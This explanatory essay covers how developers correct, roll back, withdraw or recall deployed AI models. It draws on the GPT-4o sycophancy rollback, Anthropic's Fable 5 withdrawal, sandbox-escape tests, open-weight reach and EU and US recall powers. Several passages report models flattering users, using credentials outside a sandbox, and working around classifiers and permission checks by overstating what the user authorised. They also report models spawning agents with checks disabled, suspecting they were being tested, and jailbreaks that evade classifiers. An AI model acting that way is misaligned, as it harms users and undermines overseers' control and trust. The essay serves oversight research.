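Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The report distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Testing one copy would have a good chance of revealing aims that were bad in nearly every situation, unless the model could hide them. If the aims were bad only in rare situations, most copies would behave well, and the developer might learn of the problem only from the logs of the few copies that met those situations. Anthropic considers severe, unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects little harm from the context-dependent kind. One limit it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

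In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

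The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers did not examine the monitoring systems directly. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its monitoring, and a long period without alarms would be reassuring only if the company could show that the monitoring would have caught a serious problem. It could test this by planting known examples of bad behaviour in the logs and counting how many the monitors find. Finding 90 of 100 would suggest that the monitors miss roughly a tenth of similar cases, but the company still wouldn't know how many they would miss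 if a model were trying to hide its behaviour.

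## Patching, rolling back and stopping every copy

A developer that finds a fault in its fleet can often choose between a quick patch that masks the fault and a slower fix that removes it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists 20 possible measures, from blocking a single user to destroying the model and its data. If the model is hosted, the developer can apply them without users installing anything.

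### From editing a prompt to withdrawing a model

The table compares six common corrections. The times are rough estimates, since few companies publish theirs.

| Correction | What it changes | Typical time | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Instructions in one product | Hours in an emergency, days or weeks with full testing | The model's tendency, and products with other prompts |
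| Safety classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Hours to adjust, days or weeks to retrain | The model's willingness to answer, and unfamiliar attacks |
| Tool permissions | What a copy can reach | Minutes to hours if the control already exists | The tendency to misuse access |
| Routing to an older version | Which weights answer | About a day | The older version's own faults |
| Retraining | The weights | Weeks to months | Copies still running the old version |
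| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Hours, once someone decides | Other models with the same fault |

A system prompt edit takes effect from the next message, without anyone reloading the weights, because the software sends the prompt with every request. But the model still has the tendency that caused the problem, and an instruction may only weaken it. Companies that use the model through the API write their own prompts, so they would have to make the edit themselves.

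A classifier can block a bad answer that the model would otherwise give. The developer can make an existing classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks, but it will then block more harmless requests too. Restricting tool permissions is more dependable. A copy without a network connection can't send out a customer's file, even if the model generates a command to do so, but it also can't do useful work that needs a connection.

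A developer can route requests to an older version without understanding the fault, as long as they know the older version didn't have it. This doesn't help with a weakness that every version shares, like the one that led to Waymo's flooding recall and may have gone back four years. Retraining can change what the model tends to do in every product, but the developer then has to retest the whole model, because training can disturb behaviour unrelated to the fault.

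Withdrawal is the last resort because it takes the model away from users, though a developer can do it quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive, and it announced the same day that it had to disable two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

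### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used two of these corrections, one after the other, in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT‑4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

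OpenAI took that long partly to keep the service stable. If an operator reloads a tenth of its servers at a time, the other nine tenths must carry all the traffic, so each handles about 11% more than usual. If the operator reloaded half of them at once, the load on each remaining server would double.

The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, which OpenAI had designed to make better use of memory and fresher data. It did not change existing conversations, so when someone continued a chat from that weekend, the restored model still had the earlier flattering answers in its context and could build on them.

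The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

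### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model offline by asking it prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version. The group seemed to like the update. But OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings among the reactions, so the test partly repeated the mistake in the training, much as a copy that reviews another copy's work can make the same error.

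A larger A/B test would have made the company more confident that users liked the update, but it wouldn't have shown whether the update was good for them. If 52% of users in a test prefer the flattering version, the result could easily be chance with 1,000 users, but with 100,000 it would be overwhelming evidence that people like the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measurements looked good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. Unlike users who only click a thumbs-down, volunteers can explain what bothers them, though they may not use a chatbot the way other people do.

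### What a staged rollout can catch

OpenAI took about a day to expand its rollout from the first users to all of them. A slower rollout limits the harm while the developer is still looking for faults. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, a new version fails on 1 request in 10,000, and the developer needs two days to recognise the fault. Users will get 200,000 faulty answers in that time if the new version handles all traffic, but only 2,000 if it handles 1%.

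A trial of only 30,000 requests has about a 95% chance of triggering a fault with a rate of 1 in 10,000, since the chance that the fault never appears is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%.

Recognising a faulty answer is much harder. The trial will contain only about three. If users rate 1% of answers and dislike 5% of those they rate, the developer will get about 300 ratings, 15 of them negative for various reasons. The chance that any of the three faulty answers is among the 300 is only 3%. A crash would trigger an alarm automatically, but to catch a plausible wrong answer, the developer needs a classifier, a reviewer or a persistent user who happens to check it.

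Some faults take time to appear, however much traffic the trial has. A chatbot that gradually makes people dependent on it might look harmless in a week-long trial with a million users, but a three-month trial with a thousand users would reveal the problem.

Other faults appear only under conditions that the trial lacks. The Claude Code memory bug required an idle session, so a tester who worked without a break would never have triggered it. A model that misreads a tax form could pass a trial in the months when nobody files taxes. A fault can also depend on the size of the release. A trial with 1% of Waymo's fleet would probably not have produced the backlog of requests that formed during the San Francisco power cut.

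After the April 2026 faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised to add "soak periods" for changes that might make its model less capable, meaning that each change runs for a set time before wider release. This helps with delayed faults, but if an urgent patch has to soak for two weeks, everyone stays exposed to the original problem in the meantime.

### Why ordinary release methods fit models poorly

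Software companies have long used staged rollouts, automatic tests, alarms and quick reversals. Murphy and Underwood argue in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that none of these methods transfers easily to AI models. A model may give different answers to the same input, which an ordinary program should not do. Its answers also depend on its training data, while a program's behaviour depends mainly on code that engineers can read.

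Even a simple test can wrongly flag a good answer. Murphy and Underwood imagine asking a model how many legs humans have, with "Two" as the expected answer. A new version might reply that most people have two but some have one or none. An automatic comparison would flag this as an error, although the new answer is arguably better. Alarms for slow responses can also be wrong, because a long wait usually means that something is wrong with a web page, but a model may need a long time for a hard question.

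In a staged rollout, engineers compare the new version with the old one. Murphy and Underwood point out that a model's behaviour depends heavily on what users do, which changes over time, so the comparison may take longer than the release schedule allows. Companies also tend to run several models at once, and these can affect one another, leaving no stable baseline to compare with.

Customers may not know that a service has changed. A provider can change the weights, the prompt or the safety controls without changing the name, so a service called GPT-4o may be a different system two hours later. If a customer notices worse answers, they can't tell the provider which version was the last good one.

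Murphy and Underwood also describe how Microsoft's Azure cloud service checked new models. Other language models judged the answers, and the company looked at whether enough employees had clicked a thumbs-up. These checks would probably catch outrageous answers, but they would be much weaker against flattery, because employees may enjoy it and an AI judge may have the same tendency to flatter. Many companies do less, and in a 2024 survey that the article cites, half of the people who worked with such systems said they didn't monitor how their models performed in use.

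Murphy and Underwood are most pessimistic about repairs. They write that building a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars, and that even changing the prompt or some of the fine-tuning can take days or weeks to do and test properly. The GPT-4o case partly contradicts this, since OpenAI edited the prompt in one night and restored the old weights within about two days. But it could move that fast because it was restoring something it had already tested. To get the benefits of the update without the flattery, it still had to do the slow work that Murphy and Underwood describe.

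### Blocking an attack after one example

Developers can sometimes repair a classifier from very little evidence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that no defence stops every jailbreak, so a developer should try to block each new kind soon after someone uses it.

In one method, a language model takes one successful jailbreak and writes many imitations that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each of six kinds of jailbreak, trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests, and tested it in front of three models.

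After one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often on average. The classifier did less well against variants it hadn't seen, which succeeded 93.6% less often. For one such variant, the researchers trained it on requests hidden in a simple letter-shifting code and tested it on requests in Morse code. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

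A persistent attacker can make up for even a 93.6% fall by trying many variants. Suppose a jailbreak used to work half the time and its variants now work 3.2% of the time. Someone who tries 20 different variants still has about a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. The developer could respond by suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts, one of the user restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues list.

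The improved classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. This result may be too favourable, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection. The experiment also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is necessary because the method needs an example to imitate.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 led to a more recent repair of this kind. Anthropic understood that the US government was worried about a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. Its staff reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak. If the staff were right, withdrawing Fable had removed little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

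*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The repair took at most 19 days, the time between withdrawal and return, which also included waiting for the government. Like Peng and colleagues' 99.6%, the 99% figure applies to a known technique and is weak evidence about the next one.

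### What a cautious classifier costs

Fable's safeguards had been strict from the start. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Most of the flagged requests may well have been harmless. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier flags 4% of all sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it will flag 400, of which at most one is dangerous. The other 399 users needlessly get an answer from a weaker model, though that is still better than a refusal.

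Anthropic later loosened the controls. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early tests in November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, the extra blocking under the earlier safeguards did not make the models safer.

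Developers can spread this burden unevenly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with the strong safeguards, and organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. False alarms then disrupt vetted security researchers much less, but a stolen Mythos account is more useful to an attacker.

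### From 39% to 3.1%

A classifier that screens requests to a model doesn't change how the model behaves once a request gets through. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic improved its containment and monitoring within about a month of disclosing the first incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two underlying problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier model reports and was still studying how such problems arise.

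A later model behaved much better in one relevant test. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%. At those rates, if 10,000 copies each faced one such scenario, the number using outside files or credentials would fall from about 3,900 to 310.

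*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether models will reach outside a sandbox. A model gets a routine task in a flawed sandbox, with something useful outside it. The test has 26 such sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The researchers count separately how often a model reaches outside, how often it uses what it finds, and how often it does so without any reasonable claim to permission.

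By the strictest count, misuse fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The 39% and 3.1% figures probably count any use of outside material, which would explain why they exceed the misuse figures.

Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models improved. Training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped. Without a clear cause, the company can't be sure that the next version will keep the improvement, so it now runs the test before each release. The improvement itself is also somewhat uncertain, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

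Faster corrections worked about as well in the same test. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when a system prompt described the sandbox and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. The researchers also gave models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and added an automatic check that compared each action, before it ran, with what the user wanted. With all three measures, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

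So Mythos 5 went from 25.8% to 0.1% without retraining, a larger fall than five months of new versions had achieved. But like the warning against mind viruses, the measures protect only the products whose operators adopt them, whereas new weights bring the improvement to every product that uses them. The zeros are also uncertain, since by the rule of three, no failures in 1,700 independent scenarios would still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.2%. And Anthropic cautions that these measures don't replace closing the holes in a real sandbox.

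### Deciding before the emergency

A developer loses time during an incident if it has to work out who can decide and what customers will use instead. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want AI companies to write incident plans in advance, as companies already do for cyberattacks. A plan would set thresholds for action, assign roles and include prepared messages to customers and other developers. The developer would also warn customers in their contracts that it may restrict the model at short notice.

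In one of their examples, the threshold is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting. It keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

Some harms happen too quickly for people to discuss a response. Once a model has sent someone the design of a pathogen, the company can't take it back, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filters should block such answers automatically. An automatic stop for the whole fleet is harder to justify, because it will also react to false alarms. If a system checks the fleet every minute and wrongly stops it once in a million checks, it will cause a needless shutdown about every two years. People still need to be able to act without waiting for a threshold when a problem arises that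 the plan didn't foresee.

*Deployment corrections* proposes such a plan but reports no trial of it. Some later practices resemble the proposal. When Fable's classifier passes a request to an older model, that is a kind of rollback for that request alone, and the vetting of Mythos customers is what O'Brien and colleagues call allowlisting.

### When the patch is the fault

A patch changes every copy, so a faulty one can make them all fail together. CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with a file meant to protect them. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code passed several weeks of internal tests but made the agent worse. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a serious fault, a developer that makes 50 changes a year has a 64% chance of causing at least one.

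Changes can also interact, as OpenAI's did. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and testing each change alone covers none of them. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every model that an edit to Claude Code's system prompt affects, and removes lines one at a time to see what each one does. This reveals more, but it makes fixes through the prompt slower than they used to be.

Whether to test a patch first or release it everywhere at once depends on how much harm the delay would cause. Suppose a known flaw harms 1,000 users a day, and a new patch has a 1% chance of harming 50,000 users before the developer can undo it. The expected harm from releasing the patch untested is 500 users. During a one-day trial that was certain to catch a bad patch, the existing flaw would harm 1,000 users, so the developer should release at once. If the flaw harmed only 100 users a day, the trial would be the better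 choice. An immediate release is safer when the patch can be undone quickly, as a prompt edit can, which is one reason to begin with a prompt edit.

### The control channel as a target

Anyone who can correct every copy of a model can also corrupt them all. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates, which looked genuine because they came from SolarWinds itself.

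An AI model's system prompt is even easier to change than a program. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed because the replies were out of place, but a line that slightly favoured one company's products might have stayed in the prompt for much longer.

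Developers can require two people to approve each change. Suppose 20 employees can each edit the prompt alone, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of abusing this power or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one such failure is about 2% a year. If every edit needs approval from two of the 20, the chance that enough of them fail to allow a bad edit falls to about 0.02%, assuming the failures are independent. They may not be, since one deceptive email can fool two colleagues.

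A two-person rule can also delay an urgent correction, such as one needed late on a Sunday night. Developers could reduce this problem by letting one person stop a fleet while still requiring two to change it. O'Brien and colleagues mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line halt it. Changes need the stricter rule because a person who misuses the prompt can make every copy mislead its users, perhaps for weeks before anybody notices, whereas misusing a stop button causes an outage that everyone notices.

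Models may get around a control. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks inside the company, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish its task, not to escape control. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases in a million outputs. A correction that relies on permissions therefore works best when the software that enforces them runs where the model can't change it.

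### The rising price of a stop

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. They expect developers to become more reluctant to stop a model as customers build it into their work, especially if a less careful competitor is ready to take those customers.

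For example, if a day without the model costs $10 million and a real fault would do $1 billion of harm, stopping is worthwhile once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. If growing dependence raises the cost of that day to $200 million, the developer should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. Every copy keeps running while the developer gathers the extra evidence.

Clubic's *Fable 5 est de retour avec (encore) de nouveaux garde-fous* (2026) describes the 19 days without Fable as a warning about how heavily companies rely on such models. It was only a mild test of that reliance, because Fable had been on sale for three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Stopping a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

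Limiting part of a service is less disruptive than stopping all of it. A developer can switch off one tool, limit the rate of requests or keep the model available only to customers with an urgent need. But attackers can exploit such exceptions. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company decides not to keep access open for trusted customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

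Having a fallback model reduces the cost of a stop the most. If an older model can do most of the work, a day's stop might cost $20 million instead of $200 million, and the developer could justify stopping at a 2% chance of serious harm. But the older model must be free of the fault, and it needs enough servers. If it normally handles a tenth of the traffic, it would receive ten times its usual load. The stopped model's servers could take over most of that work, but only after engineers had loaded the older model's weights onto them.

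## Copies the developer cannot reach, and who may order a change

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day the US government's order arrived because the weights were only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. If Anthropic had let people download the weights, it could not have switched off copies running anywhere else.

### Where a correction stops

A flaw in the weights persists in every kind of copy listed here until someone replaces or shields those weights. A distilled model is a partial exception, because it may not have picked up the flaw from its teacher.

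| Where the copy runs | Does the developer's patch reach it? | Does the developer see its logs? | Can the developer shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service, current version | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Developer's service, pinned version | Only safeguards outside the weights | Usually | Yes, by retiring the version |
| Another company's cloud | Once that company installs it | Seldom in full | With that company's help |
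| Isolated network | When someone carries it in | No | Only by asking the customer |
| Downloaded weights | If the operator installs it | No | No |
| Stolen weights | No | No | No |
| Another company's distilled model | No | No | No |

Requests to a pinned version still pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can put a new classifier in front of the old weights. Going through a cloud partner adds a delay. When Anthropic brought Fable back on July 1, it started with its own products. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. A patch can also be delayed if another company has to install it.

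Some governments run models on networks with no internet connection, so that secrets can't leak. An engineer has to bring in each update by hand, and the logs stay on the network. The contract may require the customer to install updates, but the developer has to rely on the customer to report whether it has done so.

Stolen weights are worse because a thief has no reason to run the developer's classifiers and can train away the model's refusals. If the developer then retires that version as too dangerous, the thief may be the only one still using it.

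The original developer may not know that a distilled model exists. A bill from July would help AI companies share information about foreign attempts to distil their models (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Sharing this information might reveal more distilled models, but it wouldn't repair them.

### Two billion downloads

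Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models are running. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama for 476 million, together about 70%.

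Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because automated test systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of servers.

People also keep building new products on old models. Meta had released few models in the previous year, yet Llama was still the base for 11% of the new fine-tuned models and other adaptations uploaded in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 69%. If Alibaba or Meta corrected a base model, everyone who had adapted it would have to repeat the adaptation on the new weights to get the fix.

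SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* examines some of the people running these models. The researchers worked with the security company Censys to scan the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to strangers. In 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 reachable computers in 130 countries.

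The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Google had already released Gemma 3, so many owners were probably a generation behind, though the scan recorded families, not exact versions. The researchers found models in the same compressed format on 48% of the computers. They warn that a flaw in how compressed models handle certain text could affect much of this network at once, but they did not find such a flaw.

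SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion" in which thousands of owners decide where and how the models run, but nearly all of them depend on a few developers. Reaching the owners would be hard, since the researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the computers. A warning campaign could at least start with the 13% that appeared in more than 100 observations each, because these computers stayed online.

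### The same flaw in two models

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase on a web page makes two models send their users' private files to a stranger. One model is hosted, the other has open weights, and each runs as 100,000 copies. The researcher tells both developers privately on the same day.

The hosted model's developer can search its logs to see whether anyone has already used the phrase. (Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days partly for this purpose, and acknowledged that the requirement hurt its relationship with them.) Within two days, the developer adds a classifier that protects the 90,000 copies on its own service, including pinned ones. Another company, which hosts 8,000 copies on its cloud, installs the classifier within a week. The last 2,000 copies, on isolated networks, have to wait for a monthly update.

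The open-weight developer has no logs to search. It can privately warn five hosting companies that run 50,000 of the copies for paying customers, and they add a filter within a week. The other 50,000 copies are on machines whose owners the developer doesn't know, so it has to announce the flaw publicly, which also tells attackers about it. If 60% of those owners hear the news and half of them act on it, 15,000 of those 50,000 copies get the fix.

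| Time since the report | Hosted copies still exposed | Open-weight copies still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Day 2 | 10% | 100% |
| Day 7 | 2% | 50% |
| Day 60 | 0% | 35% |

These numbers are invented, and the 35% depends entirely on how many owners are attentive. Still, the example illustrates that who runs a copy matters more than whether its weights are public, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can protect its customers about as fast as the developer of a closed model can.

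A flaw in Ollama shows how owners can miss a fix, although the flaw was in the program and not in any model's weights. It let an outsider read the program's memory, including passwords for other services and other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026) reports that Ollama released a fix on February 25, 2026 without marking it as a security update, so many operators never realised they should install it. The security firm Cyera made the flaw public 69 days later and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. That figure includes servers whose owners had updated, so it is an upper limit on the number exposed to attack from the internet.

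Fable can be partly compared with Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. Amazon researchers had found the Fable jailbreak that worried the government, and Anthropic names Kimi among the other models that could identify the same software flaws. The US order took Fable offline but did not affect Kimi. Anthropic later added a classifier to Fable for everyone, whereas each person running a downloaded Kimi would have to add their own. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no more dangerous than others, but it named the models it had tested, so other people could check.

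### What open weights offer in return

Anyone with the weights can examine what happens inside the model as it answers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues relied on this when they searched for attacks that would break whole pools of models. Outsiders can find flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose, and test whether a fix worked. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same model, which is impossible once a company has retired a hosted version.

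Owners can also make their own repairs by filtering inputs, retraining the model or going back to an older file without asking anyone, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. No one can push a bad change to all of them overnight, the way CrowdStrike did to its customers. A German hospital that used Fable would have lost it in June because of a decision in Washington, while a hospital running a downloaded model on its own servers would have been unaffected.

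SentinelLABS also credits open weights with making research and flexible deployment possible. But independent repair mostly helps owners who have the skill to do it, and many of the 175,108 had left their computers open to strangers. Releasing weights is also irreversible, because a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous remains available as long as anybody keeps the file, whereas a hosted one can be withdrawn. The case for open weights is therefore strong for models whose worst misuse is tolerable, and much weaker for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

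### Customers who want to keep the old version

Even when a developer can reach every copy, some users will not want the change. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some missed its writing style, and others had come to think of it as a companion.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Since only paying customers could choose it, this share probably understates how many people wanted to use it. The warmth that these users valued was close to the flattery that OpenAI had rolled back in April 2025. Developers may meet the most resistance when removing a trait that they consider harmful but users enjoy.

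Businesses have more practical reasons to keep an old version. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right and a new one gets 960, having fixed 30 and broken 20. The new version is better on average, but a company whose main product depends on one of the 20 broken tasks will see the upgrade as a fault. It will want to stay on the old version until it has rewritten and retested its prompts.

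Developers' policies give customers some control over when they switch model versions. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI's API offers dated versions alongside names that always point to a recent version. Microsoft's Azure has let customers choose to upgrade automatically, to upgrade when their version expires, or never to upgrade automatically. Customers who choose the last option lose service when Microsoft retires their version.

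Such promises make a fleet less uniform, and they slow the removal of a flaw that only new weights can fix. If a developer keeps to a 60-day notice period, customers who do nothing will keep the flawed weights for two months. In an emergency the developer can break the promise, as Anthropic had to when it withdrew Fable without notice.

A model's weights can also be worth keeping after it is retired. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make past models available again. Keeping the weights would also let the company return to an older model if a newer one failed, just as seed companies returned to their older corn lines in 1971.

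### Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall

The European Union has an explicit power to recall a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

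A provider that refuses a request under the article risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

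The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can also open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. This could work well for a flaw that takes months to understand. Christoph doubts that the office has enough people, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

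A recall order would have little effect on downloaded weights. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a provider can do none of these to a file on somebody else's computer. The provider could still stop offering the file and warn people who have it.

The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and possible corrections, to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten for a death. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

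US state laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, focus on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Neither law gives the state a specific power to recall a model. In California, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose control of a copy without having to tell the state.

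The US government used existing export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, to stop Fable and Mythos, rather than a new AI law. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Digital Policy Alert lists the order as in force from June 12 and revoked on June 30.

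Several proposals in Congress would create a more formal power, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills as they stood on December 4. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a separate House bill from July.

| Proposal | Power over a model | Other main provisions |
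|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations verify safety |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halt | Government evaluators inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a shutdown or slowdown | Companies must build the means to comply |

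Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

The power to give orders doesn't ensure that a company can carry them out. OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to stop a single run after its monitoring had flagged the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act would address this problem by requiring companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Events that could lead to an order include a model's attempts to evade shutdown, or conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company that broke the law could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

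Emergency orders of this kind work for hosted models. For open weights, the government would have to act before the release, because afterwards the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's would therefore matter most for open-weight models, because a wrong approval could not be reversed. A wrong refusal would also do more harm than it does for a hosted model, since outsiders would lose the chance to inspect and repair the weights themselves.

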